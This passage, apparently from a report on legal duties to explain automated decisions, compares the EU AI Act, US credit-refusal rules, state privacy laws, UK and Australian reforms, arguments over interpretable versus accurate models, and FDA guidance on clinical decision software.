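On paper, people have had the right to explanation in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, even though the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law in full. Under Article 113, the Act has applied since that date, with listed exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2027 for Annex III uses, but Article 86 is in a later chapter and no exception mentions it.

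The right to explanation in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, among others, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. A person seeking an explanation today could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read without the classification rules. A deployer could answer that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply.

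Article 111(2) gives the deployer a further argument. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. This covers every high-risk system in use today, and the only general exception is for banned practices. Read literally, the provision means that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and that a deployer could avoid it for years afterwards by keeping an old system unchanged. The amending regulation's preamble describes this as a grace period and mainly discusses providers and design requirements, so a court might decide that it was never meant to take away the rights of affected persons, although the wording favours the deployer.

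Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, but a private employer with an old hiring system has no deadline. This exemption for older systems does not depend on the stakes of the decision, so two applicants rejected for the same kind of job could have different rights because one employer bought its software a month before the other.

### Reasons instead of mechanics

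Górski thinks the law should require justification rather than technical explanation, a distinction he takes from the philosophy of science. We expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not an account of her brain activity or passing thoughts. He believes a bank that refuses a customer should likewise give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that leads from these to the refusal.

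He also compares the bank's score to expert evidence. Polish judges seldom depart from an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a judgment just by saying that the expert decided the matter. By analogy, a bank that writes "your score was too low" has not given a reason of its own.

Górski draws partly on studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret text with the influential words highlighted, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. He concludes that a right to technical explanation is a "regulatory fiction" because organisations can comply with it without making people any better able to act.

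This is convincing about raw attributions and weights, but less so about technical explanation as a whole. Górski himself lists counterfactual methods and methods that recommend actions, such as cancelling a credit card. "You would have got the loan with an income of £36,000" is a technical fact about the model, and an applicant needs no training to use it. A justification would help her understand why the bank considers £30,000 too little, which the counterfactual doesn't explain.

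Górski does not discuss the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which already addresses part of his complaint. An organisation can no longer meet its duty to explain by giving only a formula. The official guidelines he quotes go further towards what he wants, since they call for organisations to explain why they consider the data they used relevant.

The judgment also exposes a risk in his proposal. The Court requires an account of what the organisation did, but a justification can be sound without describing that. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justification from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep it accurate. He concedes that such models can make things up, and calls the result "seemingly convincing". Suppose the bank's network refused our applicant because of her postcode, and the language model wrote a careful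 letter about her debts. She might find the letter clear, believe it, and contest the wrong point.

The two requirements work better together. The bank could first state what produced the refusal, as the Court demands, and then defend it, as Górski wants. If her postcode was the cause, the bank would have to defend using postcodes.

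## Duties to give reasons outside the European Union

In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, to make lenders give reasons when they refuse credit. At the time, most lenders assessed applicants with simple points systems or a manager's judgement. Lenders still owe consumers the same duty for a $300 store card as for a $300,000 mortgage, whether a person or a program made the decision.

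### What a refused borrower learns

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. It has the same duty when it closes an account, worsens the terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It can't simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that marked an applicant down for the age of her car must say so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence"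 without saying that she moved too recently. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but it says more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary also describes two ways to pick the reasons from a credit score, both acceptable under US law. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed, and then list the factors on which she fell furthest behind. As in the loan example at the beginning, the choice of comparison changes the reasons given. Our applicant's letter would list income first under the first method, but under the second it would start with missed payments and might not mention income at all.

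Either could still help her. If she has never missed a payment, she can tell from the words "missed payments" that something is wrong with her file. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to tell her if it relied on outside information, such as a credit report. But she would not learn that an income of £36,000 would have been enough.

The lender must give reasons even when a human takes part in the decision. If the model rejects an application outright, the reasons must come from the score. If a loan officer makes the decision, they must come from what she reviewed, and if she refuses a borderline application after looking at both, they must come from both. The European dispute over whether SCHUFA or the lender had made the decision would matter less in the United States, because the lender owes reasons either way. It also can't just pass on the factors that lowered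 an outside credit score, since those may not be its own reasons for refusing.

Business borrowers are a partial exception. The rules depend on a company's revenue, and a lender may tell some of them its decision orally and within a "reasonable time". A company seeking millions can therefore start with weaker procedural rights than a person seeking a few hundred dollars. This makes sense if the law aims to protect those least able to demand answers, but it is the opposite of scaling explanations to the sum at stake.

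### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

The two methods in the commentary suit a scorecard, where each factor has its own points, but a neural network has no such points to compare. The lender can use a post hoc method like SHAP, but the commentary allows other methods only if they give results "substantially similar" to the two it describes, and it is unclear how to check this for a neural network.

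The limit of about four reasons can also make the letter incomplete. If the network uses 300 inputs and the four largest account for only two of the six points our applicant lacked, the letter could be accurate and still leave most of her shortfall unexplained.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) bars lenders from using a complex algorithm if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB adds that post hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for some models. This in effect restricts the use of opaque models for every credit decision, however small.

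The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) covers lenders that give their reasons by ticking boxes on a sample form. If none of the boxes matches the real reason, the lender has to write it in. A lender that turned someone down because of her profession probably couldn't write "insufficient projected income", even if it saw the profession as a sign of low future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped probably couldn't just write "purchasing history". The second example comes from a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers used places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

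The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave three reasons: it now wants to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduces the burden on companies; it is cutting back enforcement and so has less need for guidance; and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the regulator did not dispute any of their content.

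The withdrawal of the CFPB's guidance left lenders' legal duties largely unchanged. The statute, the regulation and the commentary still require accurate and specific reasons, and the guidance mostly applied that requirement to new technology. Lenders have lost its worked examples and its explicit warning about opaque models. A lender could now argue that an approximate explanation is accurate enough, and the CFPB is less likely to challenge it. State attorneys general and other regulators can still enforce federal consumer finance law.

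### Do the letters help anyone?

Congress expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain their refusals. It also expected that explanations would help refused applicants improve their finances or get mistakes corrected, and that lenders would compete harder for better-informed customers. The CFPB repeated most of these hopes in its guidance, but it supported them with a 1976 Senate report and court judgments, not with data on what people did after reading their refusal letters.

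In the credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, participants who learned more about an algorithm's workings made worse judgements on average, which gives some reason for doubt. But those participants were UK adults judging decisions in a study, whereas refused applicants in the US have a refusal letter and a credit file to check. The duty's long survival shows that lenders can tolerate it, but without figures on how many refused applicants dispute an error, and how many of them then get the loan, we can't tell whether it works for borrowers.

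The letters could reduce discrimination even if applicants throw them away, because a lender might drop a dubious factor rather than print it. The earlier cost-benefit formula omits this benefit because it counts only errors that an explanation helps to correct afterwards.

The letters are also likely to be cheap once a lender has built a system to produce them. In the earlier illustration, a €5 explanation was worth giving when a wrong decision would cost someone more than €500. If a standard letter cost 10 cents and corrected as many errors, that threshold would fall to €10. Almost every loan refusal would then be worth explaining, so a single duty for all loans could make sense even on a cost-benefit view.

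### California, Colorado and Minnesota

Several US states have extended duties to explain beyond credit. California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies already using such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny jobs, housing, education, healthcare and financial services, but only if a program replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

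People in California can ask such a company for the purpose of the system, the logic it applied to their data, and the outcome in their own case. The explanation must let them understand how the system used their data to produce its output, though the company can withhold trade secrets. A rejected job applicant could therefore get more than a general description of the software. Earlier drafts of the rules also covered systems that only help a human decide, but the agency narrowed the rules after companies complained about the cost. As a result, an applicant whose file a manager properly reviewed gets no explanation under the rules, even if the software strongly influenced the manager.

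Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026 before its main duties had taken effect. The original would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and manage their risks. The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, drops most of this and mainly requires companies to inform people about decisions. It covers consequential decisions, such as those on jobs, homes, loans and insurance, when an automated system materially influences the result. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain the system's role. The person can also seek to correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

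Colorado's duty to explain applies more widely than California's because it holds even when a human makes the decision. But a description of the system's role could contain little detail, like the employer's answer under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act that its software had ranked an applicant 40th. Colorado's attorney general is responsible for the detailed rules, which will strongly affect how specific the explanations have to be.

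Minnesota's privacy law, in force since 31 July 2025, gives people rights when a company profiles them to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as one about housing or insurance. They can question the result and learn why the profiling led to it. If feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time. They can review the data the company used and, if it was wrong, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered.

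This part of Minnesota's right comes close to a legal right to a counterfactual explanation. But it covers only actions, so a landlord could comply by telling a rejected tenant to pay off a debt, without revealing that she would also have been accepted if she were ten years younger. Minnesotans also need the other parts of the right, because a tenant rejected over someone else's unpaid bill could have done nothing differently.

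The California and Minnesota laws exempt personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so a refused applicant like ours would usually have to rely on the older federal letter, which does not have to include a counterfactual.

### The United Kingdom makes automation easier

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection law. Under the old rule, as in the EU, organisations could fully automate significant decisions only in a few listed situations. Now they generally can, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the new regime as permissive and "safeguard-led". The new rules do not cover decisions made before 5 February 2026.

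The safeguards apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them respond, get a human to step in, and contest the result. The new articles do not mention reasons. People keep a separate right of access to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The EU's top court derived a right to explanation from the same words in CK's case, and UK courts may take account of that ruling but don't have to follow it. Ministers can also add to the safeguards through regulations if Parliament approves, so they could require reasons without a new act.

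The rules are weaker for the police in some cases where a mistake could do great harm. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, public security or the rights of others, provided that a person takes a meaningful part in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. There are good reasons not to explain a decision to a suspect under surveillance, but this is another case in which higher stakes lead to stronger human checks and a poorer explanation for the person affected.

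In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that the change left individuals to enforce their rights instead of requiring companies to show why automation was permissible. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) identifies another gap: the new safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when AI materially influenced the outcome.

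Oddly, this means our bank's applicant is entitled to the safeguards if the loan officer sees only the score of 54 and approves every refusal. She loses them if the bank gives the officer a detailed explanation and time to study it, because the officer's involvement then becomes meaningful. The applicant may be better off with an attentive officer than with a right to complain, but only if the officer catches mistakes.

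In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that people often don't know AI is affecting them and that it is unclear why opaque systems produce their results. In its summary of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for stronger rules on automated decisions and more clarity about the existing safeguards. The committee insisted that the mere presence of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement.

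According to the committee, a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer must also have permission, power and time to act on that view. Crick is a government scientific adviser but was writing in a personal capacity.

The committee would grade AI duties by risk, with prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and lighter rules for tasks such as planning social events. But its proposal on explanation is closer to a threshold, covering systems with significant effects on people. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the committee's demand for "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". A benefits office could meet that duty by explaining that it uses AI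 to detect fraud, without telling a claimant why the system had flagged her.

### Australia starts with the privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make the decision or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. Refusing a government benefit or access to an important service could qualify.

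The policy has to list the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions it makes or contributes to. This requirement covers many decisions in which a human takes part, but it does not include explaining any individual result. The policy is less informative than even the general letter our bank could send. In 2023 the Australian government agreed, in full or in principle, to many wider privacy reforms, including a right to ask for meaningful information about how automated decisions are made, but Parliament left that right out of the 2024 amendments.

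### Where legislators drew the line

All of these duties are threshold rules. US credit law sets the lowest threshold because it covers even the smallest refusal of consumer credit, but it applies to only one sector.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | 1970s | Refusal of credit or worse terms | Principal reasons |
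| Minnesota | 31 July 2025 | Profiling that contributes to a significant decision | The reason and, if feasible, what would change the result |
| UK | 5 February 2026 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and ways to contest it |
| Australia | 10 December 2026 | Program makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, a significant decision | General description in a privacy policy |
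| California | 1 January 2027 | Significant decision with little or no human involvement | Logic and outcome in the person's case, on request |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | Plain account of the decision and the system's role |

Legislators had different aims. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination, and exempting small loans would have let lenders discriminate on those loans without explanation. The UK wanted to make automation easier. California and Colorado wanted to protect people without imposing costs that companies would not accept. California limited those costs largely by covering fewer kinds of decisions, and did not introduce a shorter explanation for minor ones.

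California and the UK also made the duty depend on how much a human takes part in the decision, which has no fixed connection with the stakes. Two families could lose similar houses after the same mistake, but only the family whose application no human had properly reviewed would be entitled to these safeguards.

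## The case for simple models or proven performance instead

Most of the laws described so far let an organisation use any model, provided it can explain the decisions afterwards. Some critics think this is the wrong requirement when a mistake could wreck someone's life. Some of them would require simple models instead, while others would require proof that the model performs well.

### Three rules against 130 questions

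Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for simple models. She argues that any explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If explanations match the model 90% of the time, readers can't tell which 10% are wrong.

Her main example is COMPAS, the commercial score that US courts use to help decide on bail and parole. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

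1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida, by searching for the list with the lowest value of

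share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) set it at 0.005, so a rule had to correct at least five in every thousand training cases to be included. Over ten rounds of testing on data held back from training, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. Each figure varied by almost two percentage points from round to round, so the two were about equally accurate.

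Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, which is a high error rate when someone's freedom is at stake. Both also wrongly predicted an arrest much more often for black people than for white people. A simple model can therefore be inaccurate and unfair, but its faults are easier to see. The list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences based only on his age and sex, and his lawyer can object to that after reading one line.

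Fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of 130-question forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes changed bail decisions.

A readable model also helps overseers use what they know. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't realise this. The loan officer in our running example is better off with the three-input formula. If she knows the applicant will earn £38,000 after parental leave, she can redo the sum as 40 + 38 − 6 − 10 = 62, which is above the pass mark of 60.

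### Does a simple model cost accuracy?

In the earlier cost-benefit illustration, a deeper explanation did more harm than good because it required a simpler model that was wrong 6% of the time instead of 5%. Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate. She makes this claim most firmly for data with meaningful columns, such as income or the number of missed payments.

Credit scoring provides some of Rudin's best evidence. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each factor, much like our loan formula. It won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. A bank like ours may therefore gain little from a neural network.

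Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could understand its models, it noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm would have.

The tie with COMPAS shows that courts gain no accuracy from a long, secret questionnaire, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. To argue that simple models can match more complex ones, Rudin relies on other research, which found that simple methods predict reoffending about as well as standard machine learning methods.

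Rudin also argues from theory that limited data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models may do almost equally well. She calls this group a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can read. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, though it doesn't guarantee finding one. Equally accurate models can also disagree about particular people, which is awkward for the bank. An applicant refused by one simple formula might have been accepted by another, and she wouldn't learn that even from a perfect explanation of the first.

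Later studies mostly support Rudin's claim that a model doesn't have to lose accuracy to be explainable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites four papers from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear pattern of accuracy falling as explainability rises. But an explainable model could still be much less accurate than the alternative in a particular hospital or bank.

In a well-known medical case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia better than the alternatives, but patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than other patients in the data. They had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home could have killed some of them. Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, preferred a model that let them see and correct how asthma affected the predicted risk.

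### Images, text and language models

Rudin's approach needs a different form for images, because a list of rules about individual pixels would be useless to a radiologist. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities and picks the species with the highest total. It shows users the comparisons it actually made, and so far such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

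This is much less readable than the loan formula. A user can see that the network matched two throats, but not why it matched them. Rudin accepts that interpretability means different things in different fields. That lets her rule apply to images but makes it harder to enforce, because a company could choose a definition that is easy to meet.

Language models are an even harder case, because nobody has a short formula that can read a ten-page letter from a benefit claimant. Under a strict simple-models rule, a benefits office couldn't let a language model decide the claim. The office could instead use the model to extract a few facts from the letter, ask the claimant to confirm them, and enter them into a readable formula. But if the model missed an important sentence in the letter, that sentence wouldn't affect the result, however clearly the office explained the result to the claimant.

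### Writing the rule into law

Rudin discusses two possible laws. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally good interpretable model exists. The weaker would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the stronger proposal would require deployers to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, and black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make high-stakes decisions. That seems right, because a deployer can show that the simple models it tried were less accurate, but not that every untried one would be. In practice the law would come close to banning black boxes, even where a complex model is better.

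The weaker law avoids this problem but is easier to game. A company that wants to sell a complex model has little reason to try hard to build a good simple one, and could truthfully report that its half-hearted attempt did badly. Rudin hopes that fear of criticism would prevent this. A contest like FICO's would be a stronger check, because it would give outsiders a reason to find the best simple model.

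She also expects companies to resist, since nobody can charge for each use of three published rules. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. A good simple model can take more time and expertise to build than a complex one, but she argues that this costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the related point that the field's habits developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements.

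### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies moods. Patients take both because experience and trials have shown that they help. Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with drastic operations, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the disease from coming back, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

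According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex John London applies this lesson to medical AI, arguing that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work, so it makes no sense to hold AI to a higher standard. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain will miss more diagnoses and send more people for unnecessary tests. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly called explainable AI in healthcare a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients and recommended rigorous testing instead.

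On this view, higher stakes call for more proof that a system works. A film recommender might need none. A model that helps to choose chemotherapy doses would need trials against current practice, monitoring after its release, and a ban on untested uses. People would also need a way to appeal. Supporters can accept that the pneumonia model was dangerous and attribute the danger to the way hospitals might have used it. The network correctly predicted who would survive with normal care, but nobody had tested it as a way to decide who needed that care.

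Some supporters of the performance view also require some understanding of what a model relies on. According to Buijsman, Durán and Jongsma would reject a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces, even if it passed its tests, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms. It also argues that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, which they should pursue directly. As Buijsman summarises her argument, an auditor can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, even without being able to interpret the model.

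This works well when the concern is discrimination, but it doesn't help our loan applicant with her flatmate's missed payment. For that she needs information about her own case, whether or not we call it an interpretation of the model.

Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, oppose a legal requirement for explainable AI on the grounds that current methods often fail to meet the conditions that would justify one. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also criticises a general requirement but ends up close to Rudin's position. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, regardless of whether AI made it, so a refused loan needs an explanation but an accurate weather forecast doesn't. For decisions that need one, he would allow only traditional software whose considerations people have written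 in by hand.

His "catch" is that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. If we know that, he argues, we can program them directly and don't need machine learning. This goes too far, because a bank can know that income, debt and missed payments are fair considerations without knowing whether a missed payment should lower a credit score by ten points or four. It can learn the weights from data and still get a formula anyone can read, which is what Rudin recommends.

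### What testing can miss

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients. The model is wrong for 20% of the 100 patients who have a rare combination of illnesses and for 2% of the others. Doctors are wrong for 3% of all patients.

| | Patients | Model's mistakes | Doctors' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 198 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 218 | 300 |

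The model makes 82 fewer mistakes overall, so a hospital that looked only at the totals would adopt it, and the small group would be much worse off. The hospital could report results for each group separately, but only if someone thought to look for this combination. A doctor might notice the problem if an explanation showed that the model had ignored one of the illnesses.

Trial results can also stop applying. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the machine rather than the patient's lungs. Such a model could do well in one hospital and fail in another, or fail in the same hospital after an equipment change. Monitoring should eventually detect the drop in accuracy, but only after the model has misread some patients' scans. Rudin thinks a readable model would have revealed the problem at the start, and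 concedes that even a post hoc explanation would have too.

Outside medicine, an organisation often can't measure how well its model performs. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed another crime. The bank can count the borrowers it wrongly accepted but can only estimate the number of applicants it wrongly refused, who have the strongest interest in an explanation. The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because a drug trial also follows the patients who didn't get the drug.

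Even if a perfectly run trial shows that a model is right 95% of the time, a refused applicant can't tell whether her case is among the 5% it gets wrong. Under the performance view, she can appeal, but without reasons she has to guess what to dispute.

Buijsman also objects that, even judged by performance, a model's accuracy matters less than the accuracy of the final decision, which a person usually makes in high-stakes cases. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another study, by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with a more accurate AI system made worse decisions overall than those with a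 less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

These results show that a hospital can't infer the benefit to patients from a model's test score alone, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. A supporter of the performance view could reply that hospitals should test doctors and software together, as they would work on the ward, which seems a fair answer. Grote makes a similar demand of medical AI in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem to the extent that it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or makes it harder for doctors to reach good decisions with it.

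Others in the medical debate are less willing to give up explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees with Rudin, arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions.

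### Software that a doctor can check

American law makes a doctor's ability to check the software a partial substitute for official review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and can require developers to submit evidence before they sell a product. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a device at all. It has to meet four criteria:

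1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information of the kind doctors normally discuss, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

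The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in 2022 guidance that drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. It is not binding, but developers use it to work out whether they need to deal with the FDA.

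To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language what data the software needs, roughly how the algorithm works, which patients' data was used to develop it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about her patient and point out any missing information. The FDA wants the most useful details to come first, to avoid overloading her.

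Two of its examples show that disclosure can determine whether software is regulated as a device. Software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can avoid device regulation if it gives the doctor the full clinical studies, identifies those that best match her patient, and shows her the basis for the ranking. Similar software that ranks treatments for depression counts as a device if it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the closest matches. A third example, a program trained on 100,000 cases to suggest what to do after a mammogram, counts as a device because the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it uses or which factors influenced its advice most.

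Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on its explanation, even when the stakes are very high. A program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant can be exempt from the FDA's device requirements if doctors can check it and use it for planning before the operation. The law does provide some protection based on stakes, since the exemption doesn't cover software in the FDA's highest-risk class, and the government can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

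Urgency matters more than severity in the FDA's examples. Software that warns of a stroke or sepsis always counts as a medical device, because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can avoid regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. This is a sensible limit on any rule that ties the depth of explanation to the stakes, because a deeper explanation adds nothing when nobody has time to use it. In those cases, doctors have to rely on the software having been tested.

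This exemption does not cover software for patients and carers. A hospital doctor can use an unregulated program because she can check its advice, while a patient using a similar program at home relies on the FDA's device rules.

Neither Rudin nor London would be satisfied with this arrangement. The software can still use a complex model, since the FDA asks for a description of the general approach, however complex or secret the software is. A developer could describe the data and the studies accurately without being able to explain what the network did with them. Developers should also report their test results, but the guidance sets no minimum accuracy. A mediocre but well-documented program might avoid device regulation, while an excellent program that doctors can't check would be subject to it.

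The rule relies on doctors having the time and training to review the advice, and on them actually reviewing it. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test this with users. If doctors skim the explanation and accept the recommendation, patients get neither a real human check nor an independent review of the software.

Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box medical systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

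### What the public would choose

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of how people in the US and UK value the two qualities, with 2,475 participants. When accuracy wasn't in question, people wanted more explanation as the stakes rose. In samples representative of each country, they rated explanation about 1.5 points more important, on a five-point scale, for high-stakes uses of AI than for low-stakes ones. In one study, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs.

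These uses differ in many ways besides their stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues also varied the stakes within the same task, such as deciding who gets a vaccine. The 84 participants in that study still rated explanations 0.85 points more important when the stakes were higher.

The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favored accuracy, especially when the stakes were higher. In the first of these studies, 112 people each saw both high-stakes and low-stakes versions of a task. When 1,344 other people each saw only one version, the effect of the stakes remained but was extremely small.

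People therefore seem to support a graded rule as long as it doesn't reduce accuracy, and to prefer accuracy over explanation when they have to choose. But the slider presented an extreme choice. A system that is "not at all accurate" is worthless however well someone explains it, while a real hospital might be choosing between 95% accuracy and 94%. Nussberger and colleagues also suspect that their instructions favoured accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes. And if Rudin is right about credit and criminal justice, people often don't have to choose between the two.

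UK citizens' juries cared more about accuracy in medicine than in other fields. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two juries of 18 people, who each spent five days comparing three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. Their preference makes sense because accuracy is easier to test in medicine than in, for example, lending. A hospital can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

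## Whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions

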